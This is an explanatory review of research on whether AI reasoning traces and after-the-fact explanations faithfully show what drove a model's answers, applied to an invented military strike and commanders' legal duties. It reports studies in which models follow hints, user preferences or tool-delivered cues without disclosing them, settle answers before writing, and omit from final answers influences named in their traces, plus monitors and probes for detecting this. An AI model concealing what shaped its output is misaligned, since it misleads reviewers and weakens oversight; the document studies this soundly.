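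Gema and colleagues tested one remedy, instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. The gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came mainly from the models becoming less forthcoming about cues in the user's message.

They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect which answers followed the user's preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read the trace. Adding the trace to the question, context and answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace in every condition.

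These cues were about opinions, and a model may adjust its tone to suit a reader without making anything like a decision that a trace could record. Intelligence about a building is a different kind of input. But the files a targeting system retrieves could easily include messages in which a commander sounds convinced that a certain building is a headquarters. Such messages would be raw preference cues delivered by a tool.

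### Shortening and altering the trace

Unlike the hint test, which changes the question and checks whether the trace reflects the change, some tests alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed several of these in 2023, using Claude models. They cut the trace short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless text. How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly from task to task.

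*CASE* (2026) defines the filler test as replacing the whole trace with dots, asking for the answer again and counting how often it changes. In the invented case, an investigator would replace the page of reasons with dots and ask the system to finish. If it still named the same building, the written reasons were not needed for the choice.

A low score on such tests shows that the written steps were unnecessary, not that they were false. A person who already knows that seven eights are 56 can still write out a correct addition. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked four models to solve 100 school arithmetic problems with and without written steps. The steps changed the answer in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta calls this rate faithfulness, but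 it mainly measures how often the model needed to write out the steps.

Some of Mehta's figures are also hard to explain. Claude's score rose from 27 to 89 per cent when each problem had five attempts instead of one. The test scores each attempt separately, so extra attempts should barely change the average. The jump suggests a measurement fault rather than a change in how the model reasons.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after every sentence and made the model answer each time. They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only traces in which the written reasoning had clearly helped. In most of these traces, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer, and the rest of the trace hardly affected that answer. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached its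 final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of the text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the turning point left the final answer unchanged in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for the same change after it. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the model could still read the undamaged first part in those runs. Even so, the early text clearly affected the answer. The later text often contained phrases of doubt and rechecking that had little effect on the result.

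A careful reader can sometimes tell, without running the model, that a trace leaves out part of what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 a few lines later without comment. The final answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

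### Answers settled before the writing stops

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that uses the network's internal values partway through a trace to predict which option the model will finally choose. They compared the probe's predictions with the answers the model gave when forced to answer early, and with a second language model's classification of whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

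On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy almost from the start. The model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA questions, both methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained for that model even on the harder questions.

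One question was about what the term "New World Order" had meant. From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with more than 90 per cent confidence. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote about a difference between two versions of the language.

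In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU questions, the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. Backtracking and second thoughts appeared less than half as often in these traces as in the others. A visible change of mind is therefore some evidence that the model had been uncertain, but it is weak evidence of when the uncertainty ended, because the researchers found no consistent link between the timing of these passages and shifts in the probe's output. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' finding that models keep expressing doubt after their answer has stabilized.

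Suppose the page in the invented case had included a paragraph that discussed whether the building might be a shelter and concluded that it was not. A reviewer could not be sure from this that the system weighed civilian use before recommending the strike, because the recommendation might have been settled before the model wrote anything about civilians. The paragraph could still be correct, and the officer could still have learned from it.

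### Which sentences made the difference?

Even if the decisive step is in the trace, a reader may not recognize it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by restarting the model from that point many times:

importance of a step = (chance of the same final answer when the model continues after the step) − (chance of the same final answer when it continues from just before the step)

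The researchers estimated each chance from 50 restarts. In one geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively" and proposed looking for an error. The first made no difference, but in the second the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, which raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Steps like the second were rare. In mathematics problems, only about 2 per cent of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, clearly shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then had other language models read the traces and rate the importance of each step. The best of them did better than random guessing, but on a standard measure it scored only a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, and 10 to 20 per cent of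 it when the answer was right. Traces with wrong answers may be easier to rate because the model often invented the answer in the last step, where a judge can easily guess that a shift occurred.

The judges were language models, so the study does not measure how well an officer or a lawyer would do. It suggests that the text alone contains limited information about which steps mattered. The measure is also limited, because a logically essential step can score zero if the model would have reached the same answer from any point in the trace.

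Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author was not. The hint raised the share of answers that sided with the author from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of traces containing at least one step that mattered fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint had largely decided the answer in advance, and in most traces the reasoning that followed did not change it.

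### When the model has to write

Traces are more informative in experiments where the model needs them to complete the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It accepted that people should not take everything in a trace at face value, but asked whether traces contain enough for developers to monitor their models in practice. Its researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's progress report for June to August 2025, when a model had to write out steps to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Du and colleagues note that Emmons and colleagues (2025) also found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them for the task.

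A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation has to pass through the written text. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning, rather than a story about its thinking. A model can act on a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but if the same opinion were in a difficult cipher, the model would have to decode it in the trace, where a reader could see it.

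This argument is convincing for calculations, and the results of Boppana and colleagues on hard questions support it, but it is less convincing for simple influences. A model could write out every step of a blast damage estimate because it needs to, and still leave out that it started with that building because of one line in an old list. METR's result also concerns whether a monitor could tell that the model had used a clue, which a trace can show without giving a full account of the decision.

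Models also need to write less as they improve, so a task that one model can solve only by writing out its steps may not require this of its successor. Boppana and colleagues found that in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could detect the final answer to MMLU questions earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones. Du and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and found that the share of responses likely to be right before the first step rose with model size, from 25 to 39 per cent.

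### Does a missing hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. They argue that a trace omitting one of four influences may still report the other three accurately.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 per cent of the traces unfaithful. When they replaced those traces with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent of cases in one. The text had therefore contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint. A further analysis indicated that part of the hint's influence had passed through the wording of the trace.

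They also generated 128 traces per question to see whether any would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for Google's gemma-3-4b, but below 50 per cent for the other two models. When the hint was in file tags or visual markings, generating more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

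The 90 per cent figure shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. If each trace independently had only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen traces would still be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. A reviewer has only the one trace that the system wrote on the night of the strike.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to disclose every factor critical to the answer, so they would call a seriously incomplete trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the text false. But a trace that omits the model's reliance on an outdated target list misleads the reviewer, whether or not researchers call it unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava also worry that developers will train models to mention hints instead of reflecting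 their real reasons. More generally, training that rewards good-looking traces can make them less informative.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A word search alone gave a disclosure rate of 74.4 per cent, the word search with a panel of models gave 82.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7 per cent. The results differed most for the professor's opinion. The panel method counted 883 traces as disclosing that opinion when Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice.

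Scoring methods can disagree because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. In its trace, a model might note that a professor favours C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then give an argument for C. A word search counts that as disclosure, but a judge who asks whether the trace presents the opinion as a reason for the answer may not. The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's two main methods gave disclosure rates of 94.8 and 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study. Scoring is not the only difference between the studies, since Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been updated.

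Nobody can settle these disputes by checking the scores against a model's actual reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that without independent knowledge of that reasoning, every existing measure is a proxy. Some researchers have built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps must have occurred, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that results from such tasks may not carry over to other tasks or models.

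Many engineers nevertheless assume that a trace is a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 217 depended on this assumption. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did.

### Which experiments resemble target assessment?

None of these experiments asked a model to assess a target. Most used exam questions or mathematics problems with one correct answer. The closest in form, by Gema and colleagues, concerned users' opinions. Applying these results to the invented case therefore takes some judgment.

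The way a targeting system receives information suggests that its reasoning traces would disclose little of what influenced its answers. Most of its inputs would come through tools, and many would be raw reports. Gema and colleagues found the fewest recorded decisions for this combination. The inputs would probably also include earlier recommendations and the views of senior officers, which resemble the hints that models disclosed least often in Young's tests when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

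A trace is more likely to show what produced the answer when the task is difficult. Recognizing that a building with radio signals and military vehicles outside is probably a headquarters is a quick match to a familiar pattern, and a capable model may make it before writing anything. Estimating how many people would be in the basement at four in the morning, and what a particular bomb would do to the floor above them, takes several dependent steps, so the trace is more likely to contain the working that produced the figure. A reviewer might therefore have good reason to trust the trace's calculation of civilian harm but little reason to trust its explanation of why the system chose the building.

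Instead of guessing, an armed force could rerun several hundred past recommendations with an outdated list entry added to the retrieved files, then count how often the recommendation changed and how often the trace mentioned the entry. It would need to repeat the test after each model update, since disclosure rates differ widely even between models from one developer. It should also report results under more than one scoring method. The rate would describe the system in general and would not show whether the trace from one night was complete.

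## Are explanations produced after the answer more reliable?

An explanation produced after the answer is more reliable than a reasoning trace only if someone can test it against the system's behaviour. A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, and a separate explanation tool can produce different results depending on its settings. The best evidence comes from changing the input and running the system again.

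An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. But *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explanation may still describe the decision accurately, as a driver can correctly explain why she braked.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped how those parts affected one another. The model used two routes at once. One produced an estimate of about 92, and the other produced the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

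The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. When the researchers mapped this longer conversation, they found the same two routes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

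In a medical example from the same study, the model's explanation was more accurate. The model read about a pregnant patient with pain and high blood pressure and was asked to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but parts of the network associated with it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. The explanation therefore named a step the model had used to reach its answer, although a reader could not have known this from the wording.

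These two examples do not show how often such explanations are right. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

### Influences missing from the visible answer

An officer usually sees the model's final answer, which follows the trace and may include reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined how often that answer also mentions an influence mentioned in the trace. The study reused responses from Young's hint tests on twelve open-weight models and, with slightly different filtering, counted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint. A program searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

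In 55.4 per cent of cases, the words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. In the remaining 48 cases, or 0.5 per cent, they appeared only in the answer.

The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its trace ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 38.7 per cent when the hint was a professor's opinion, which models often repeated in their answers. It was 72.2 per cent when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer before.

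Young hypothesizes that training which rewards only the final answer may teach models to leave such influences out of that answer. But the prompts did not ask for reasons, so an officer who asked for a full explanation might be told about more of these influences. The word search is also crude, because it counts "source" or "evaluation" as a mention of certain hints even if the model used the word for something else.

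### Do a model's explanations predict its behaviour?

One way to test an explanation without looking inside the model is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

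The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without the explanation and 82.05 per cent with it, which cut their error rate by about 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour.

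Most of that information did not depend on the model having any special knowledge of itself, and a well-informed outsider could have supplied it. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 models' explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The difference was statistically clear in all five model families, but was never more than 4.3 percentage points. Nisbett and Wilson had concluded something similar about people, who seemed to work out a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

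Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on diabetes cases. A strike decision has features of both, since it involves classifying a building from data and weighing lives.

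The study also compared the explanations with reasoning traces, but only for the Qwen 3 models. The explanations consistently predicted behaviour better. They averaged 135 words and the traces 722, so the predictor may have found the relevant factors more easily in the explanations. This is some evidence for asking a model for its reasons, but it does not isolate the effect of asking afterwards, because the researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

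Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and "may not provide sufficient assurance for safety-critical settings". A reviewer examining a single strike cannot tell from the average whether the explanation for that strike is one of the misleading ones.

### Training a model to describe itself

Models may explain themselves poorly partly because nobody has trained them to do it well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

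The trained copy was right in 83.4 per cent of cases, and the untrained model in 8.9 per cent. The untrained model predicted a change in its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had selected the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1 per cent after the same training, which suggests that the trained copy used information about its own workings that the other model lacked.

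This kind of training could make a targeting system's explanations more useful to the officer on duty, who has no time for experiments. It helps a later reviewer less, because a reviewer with access to the system can remove the old target list and run the system again. The correct answers in the training data were produced the same way, by removing the hint and rerunning the model. Li and colleagues say that people must check such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

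### The fishing boat and the harpoon

Image classifiers do not produce written reasons, so engineers explain their output with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to that output. For a picture, the result is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas that contributed most.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical submarine with such a system. Its periscope camera detects three vessels. The software labels two as civilian, cannot classify the third, and warns the officer. The white paper also reports a test of the idea on a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave a score of 28 per cent to "training ship", a civilian class, and 20 per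 cent to "patrol boat", a military one.

The officer opens two heat maps, one for each label. A method called RISE produces them by repeatedly hiding random patches of the picture and recording how the score changes. The military map highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. The submarine then dives to avoid a collision. The software logs the officer's clicks, so an investigator could later confirm that the officer opened the maps.

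The heat map helped because it led the officer to an object that a person could identify. It did not identify the harpoon, and it might have marked the same place if the object had been a gun. A heat map also cannot show that the classifier had never learned what a whaling ship looks like, which was the underlying problem according to the white paper. A company that sells military sensors chose the picture as an illustration, so the example does not show how often heat maps help in practice.

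### Why attribution methods disagree

Two sound attribution methods can give different results for the same output because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier uses the old target list and a photograph of the parked vehicles to score how likely the building in the invented case is to be a headquarters. The score is 10 with neither input and 90 with either one or both.

| What the method measures | Photograph | Old target list |
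|---|---|---|
| Points lost on removing this input and keeping the other | 0 | 0 |
| Points gained on adding this input to nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Average gain over both orders of adding the inputs | 40 | 40 |

All three rows are correct. SHAP, a widely used method that draws on the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit, uses averages like those in the last row. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered versions of the input, could give anything from almost 0 to 40 here, depending on how much weight its user gives to versions that differ greatly from the original. Image methods involve similar choices, such as whether to hide a patch with grey or with a blur.

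A defence ministry could therefore truthfully report that the old list contributed nothing, while a lawyer for the survivors could also truthfully report that it contributed 80 points. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that such explanations fail when the party giving them and the party judging them have opposing interests, because the first party can choose the method and its settings, and usually no independent standard shows which result is right.

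The methods also describe a system's behaviour rather than its mechanism. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that LIME and SHAP fit a justification to a prediction that is already fixed, and that justification may not reflect how the system produced the prediction. This matters less to a reviewer than the choice of settings, because a reviewer can check whether the old list could have changed the recommendation by comparing the system's behaviour with and without it, even without knowing how the network works inside.

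### What would have changed the output?

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have led to a different output. In the usual definition, it is the smallest such change:

counterfactual = the input closest to the original for which the system gives a different output

An explanation of what would have changed a system's recommendation should identify the smallest such change. Saying that the system would not have recommended a building as a target if one line of an old list had been missing is much more informative than saying that it would not have done so if the building had been an empty field, which is true but useless.

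Models are poor at finding the smallest change to a case that would alter their answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They used only two to four facts per case and ran every possible combination, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. Then they asked each model what would have to be different about a case for the model to give the other answer.

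When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse a model's prediction, the changes usually worked but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that reversed its prediction, but on house prices its changes exceeded the smallest one that would have worked by an average of 42 per cent of the whole range. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often gave the largest house possible, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested changes too small to reverse their predictions. On the income questions, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

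A later study is more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and short statements so that the same model would classify them differently. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edits were generally small, but the researchers did not know the smallest edit possible, so they could not test whether the edits were larger than necessary, as they were in the earlier study.

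They also asked the model to name the key evidence before editing the text. The edits then more closely matched the passages that people considered important, but they changed the model's classification less often. This supports the worry of Bordt and colleagues in a new setting, because someone who writes the right prompt can get an explanation that seems more sensible but is less accurate.

Anyone with the system can check a counterfactual claim, so an investigator does not have to trust the model's answer. Suppose the officer in the invented case had asked what would have changed the recommendation, and the model had replied that it would have rejected the building if the footage had shown civilians going in. The investigator can add a report of civilians at the door and run the system again. If the system still recommends the building, the model's statement was false. A rejection would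 prove the statement true, but would not prove that the empty footage led the system to choose the building in the first place.

The investigator still has to decide which changes to try, and may not think of the ones that matter. Siegel and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model answered with near certainty that the text left this open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model answered with 94 per cent confidence that he was outdoors, and its explanation did not mention the word.

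Removing inputs one at a time also misses cases like the one in the table above, where either of two inputs is enough. Removing them in combination addresses this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty retrieved documents have more than a million.

### Reading the network's internal values

Some tools look for evidence in a network's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. The simplest is a probe, such as the one Boppana and colleagues used to predict a model's final choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that on some reasoning tasks a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any of its trace. The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned. This shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the probe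 had found something that influenced the answer.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced a more elaborate tool called VERITAS, which classifies a whole trace as faithful or unfaithful. It works in four steps:

1. Feed a question and its finished trace through a language model, and record the activations at each layer of the network.
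2. Translate the activations into words that they make the model more likely to write.
3. Compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions to find the words that distinguish them.
4. Train a simple classifier on where those words appear and how their strength changes through the trace.

Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were stronger inside the network during faithful traces, whether or not they appeared on the page.

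The researchers tested VERITAS with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five sets of traces. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the tool's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen and 0.737 with Llama, while the best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. With Llama, VERITAS's scores ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on questions with planted hints.

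Suppose a tool correctly classifies 75 per cent of both faithful and unfaithful traces, and an armed force has 100 traces, of which 20 are unfaithful. The tool would flag 15 of the 20 unfaithful traces, but also 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The tool might be accurate enough for choosing which strikes to investigate, but not for deciding what happened in a particular strike.

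VERITAS may also not detect exactly what its makers intend. Other models wrote most of the traces, and the researchers replayed them through the two small ones, so the activations show how Qwen or Llama processes another model's text, not what happened in the model that wrote it. Human experts decided which traces were faithful in four of the five sets. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, those labels may partly reflect how coherent a trace looks. Wang and colleagues advise treating the tool's results as a diagnostic aid and not as the truth about a model's behaviour.

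### Which of these could a reviewer reproduce?

Removal tests and counterfactuals are the easiest explanations for a reviewer to check, if the armed force has kept the system and that night's inputs and lets the reviewer run them. If the system recommended the building as a target in 96 of 100 runs with the old target list and in 11 of 100 without it, a second investigator could confirm the result without knowing anything about neural networks.

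RISE and LIME need no more access than that, because they only alter the input and record the output. But a reviewer who reruns the ministry's method with the same settings will probably get the same result, which shows that the ministry calculated correctly but not that it chose a suitable method. It is better to choose several methods before seeing any results, then report where they disagree.

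Tools that read activations require the network's internal values, which companies that sell online access to a model do not normally provide. A force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could supply them. A reviewer could then replay a saved trace through the same model that wrote it, which would avoid one weakness of the VERITAS experiments. To train the tool, the reviewer would still need a set of targeting traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Mapping a network the way that exposed the two routes to 95 takes far more work. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words, and a targeting system's input could run to thousands.

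The model's own account is the easiest explanation to obtain but the hardest to confirm. A reviewer can ask the system again why it chose the building, but the reply is newly generated text, and getting the same reply ten times does not make it true. When asked how it adds two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku might well describe carrying the 1 every time, even though it computes the sum differently. The account is still useful as a list of claims to test. If it cites the drone footage as decisive, for example, the reviewer can remove the footage and see whether the recommendation changes.

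An outside inquiry that has only the printed page cannot do any of this. Even if it learned that the system used a public model and downloaded a copy, it would not have the retrieved files, so it would be testing a different decision.

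## May a commander rely on reasons supplied by an AI system?

A commander may rely on an AI system's reasons to the extent that a reasonable commander would have, given the time available for checking and the system's record on similar cases. The law requires a human judgment on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not require the commander to understand a neural network. Experiments suggest that written reasons do little to help people notice wrong advice.

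When an officer relies on reasons supplied by an AI system, a reviewer judges the officer's decision. The reviewer treats those reasons as part of the information the officer had, alongside sources such as intercepts and footage.

### Relying on information from others

Commanders seldom see a target themselves. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I, which accepts that people who order attacks depend on what others tell them. According to the commentary, they must still ask for more information if they have even slight doubt, and their evaluation of the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy".

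Relying on information from others can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong and civilians die. Before a strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019, allied Syrian forces assured the ground commander that no civilians were in the area. American special forces could see none, and drone video showed none. The strike killed between 4 and 64 civilians, depending on the source. An Army general who reviewed it concluded that the commander had relied on inaccurate data through no fault of his own.

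Voss also cites a RAND Corporation warning, from a study of the fighting in Raqqa, that the same Syrian forces probably collected intelligence less carefully than American units did. A force faces more uncertainty when it acts on information from an organization whose methods it does not control. A commander who uses an AI system bought from a contractor is in a similar position.

### Does the commander need to know how the system reached its answer?

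Scott Sullivan argues in his Lieber Institute article that commanders need to understand the basis of a targeting system's output. He writes that they may not understand it because the developer or the armed force keeps the details secret, because users lack technical knowledge, or because the network's calculations don't correspond to any human line of thought. He considers the last problem the most serious because neither disclosure nor training would solve it.

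His argument is clearest for precautions. An attacker must verify the target, and a commander can hardly do so without knowing what information led the system to choose it and how the system weighed that information. Sullivan makes a similar point about proportionality. If a system has balanced civilian harm against military advantage and the commander doesn't know how, the commander has lost control of part of the assessment and can't tell which part.

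An officer who relies on an AI system's reasons needs to know what information the system used, because the officer cannot verify a claim about radio signals, for example, without the intercepts. Knowing how the system weighed that information matters less, unless the officer treats the system's ranking as evidence in itself. For proportionality, it is better for the commander to do the balancing, because an explanation of how the software did it would not make the result the commander's own judgment.

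Sullivan wants governments to give explainability a higher priority. He notes that NATO's first AI strategy named it as a core principle, but the revised version set no goals for it. A 2023 declaration led by the United States calls only for transparent and auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan's prediction that using systems nobody understands will inevitably end in catastrophe goes well beyond the evidence in his article.

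When a language model writes out its reasons, the trace often leaves out things that influenced the answer. An armed force could therefore meet a requirement for written explanations and still leave its commanders without the knowledge Sullivan thinks they need.

### Numbers and the judgment of proportionality

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) accepts that decision-support systems can improve awareness of the battlefield and even help to protect civilians. But she worries that they reduce the question of whether harm would be excessive to arithmetic, and that commanders gradually stop exercising the judgment the proportionality rule depends on.

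The non-combatant casualty cutoff value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008 a cutoff of 35 sent decisions on urban strikes as high as the US defence secretary. The cutoff determines who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. But an officer who sees an estimate of 20 deaths and a cutoff of 35 may feel that the legal question has been answered, even though 20 deaths could be plainly excessive if the target is a single lorry.

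Dorsey is right that no formula converts lives into military advantage. She also claims that people rely on numbers in place of judgment, but that needs evidence from observing how people behave. Numbers can also improve judgment. The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, and an officer who expects about 20 deaths can weigh that harm more precisely than one who expects "some".

The officer needs to know what the estimate covers. The American method for estimating collateral damage has five levels of increasingly detailed analysis, according to Voss. To estimate how many people are in a building, analysts often use tables based on normal patterns of life, which people in a bombed city do not follow. The method considers only direct effects near the target, and if analysts mistake a house for part of a military compound, the estimate leaves out the people in it. In the invented case,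 an estimate of zero could follow correctly from the method for an office block at night and still miss eleven people in the basement.

A language model could displace the commander's judgment more completely than a numerical estimate does. An estimate of 20 deaths leaves the commander to decide whether that is excessive, but a statement that the harm "would not be excessive" supplies the conclusion. A force that shares Dorsey's concern could limit its system to listing the expected harm and the expected advantage.

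### When software makes more information available

Other military lawyers emphasize what commanders gain from these tools. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, discusses counterfire (firing at the enemy's artillery). The US Army has AI systems, including the Maven Smart System, that combine data from many sensors and recommend attacks faster than a human staff could. The Pentagon's manual requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith. Ezekannagha argues that these systems change what is "available" because they sort material that nobody could otherwise read in time.

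She holds that good faith now includes learning how the tools work and using them properly. She leaves open whether a commander who ignores such a tool breaches the rule. She does not think commanders must accept every recommendation, but they still need to recognize signs of faulty or incomplete inputs. Like Dorsey, she thinks the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a recommendation whose proportionality assessment already appears settled.

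Counterfire is a favourable example for her argument. An enemy gun is a military objective by its nature, so the main doubt is whether it is still where the system places it. It is much harder to establish whether a three-storey building is a headquarters or a shelter.

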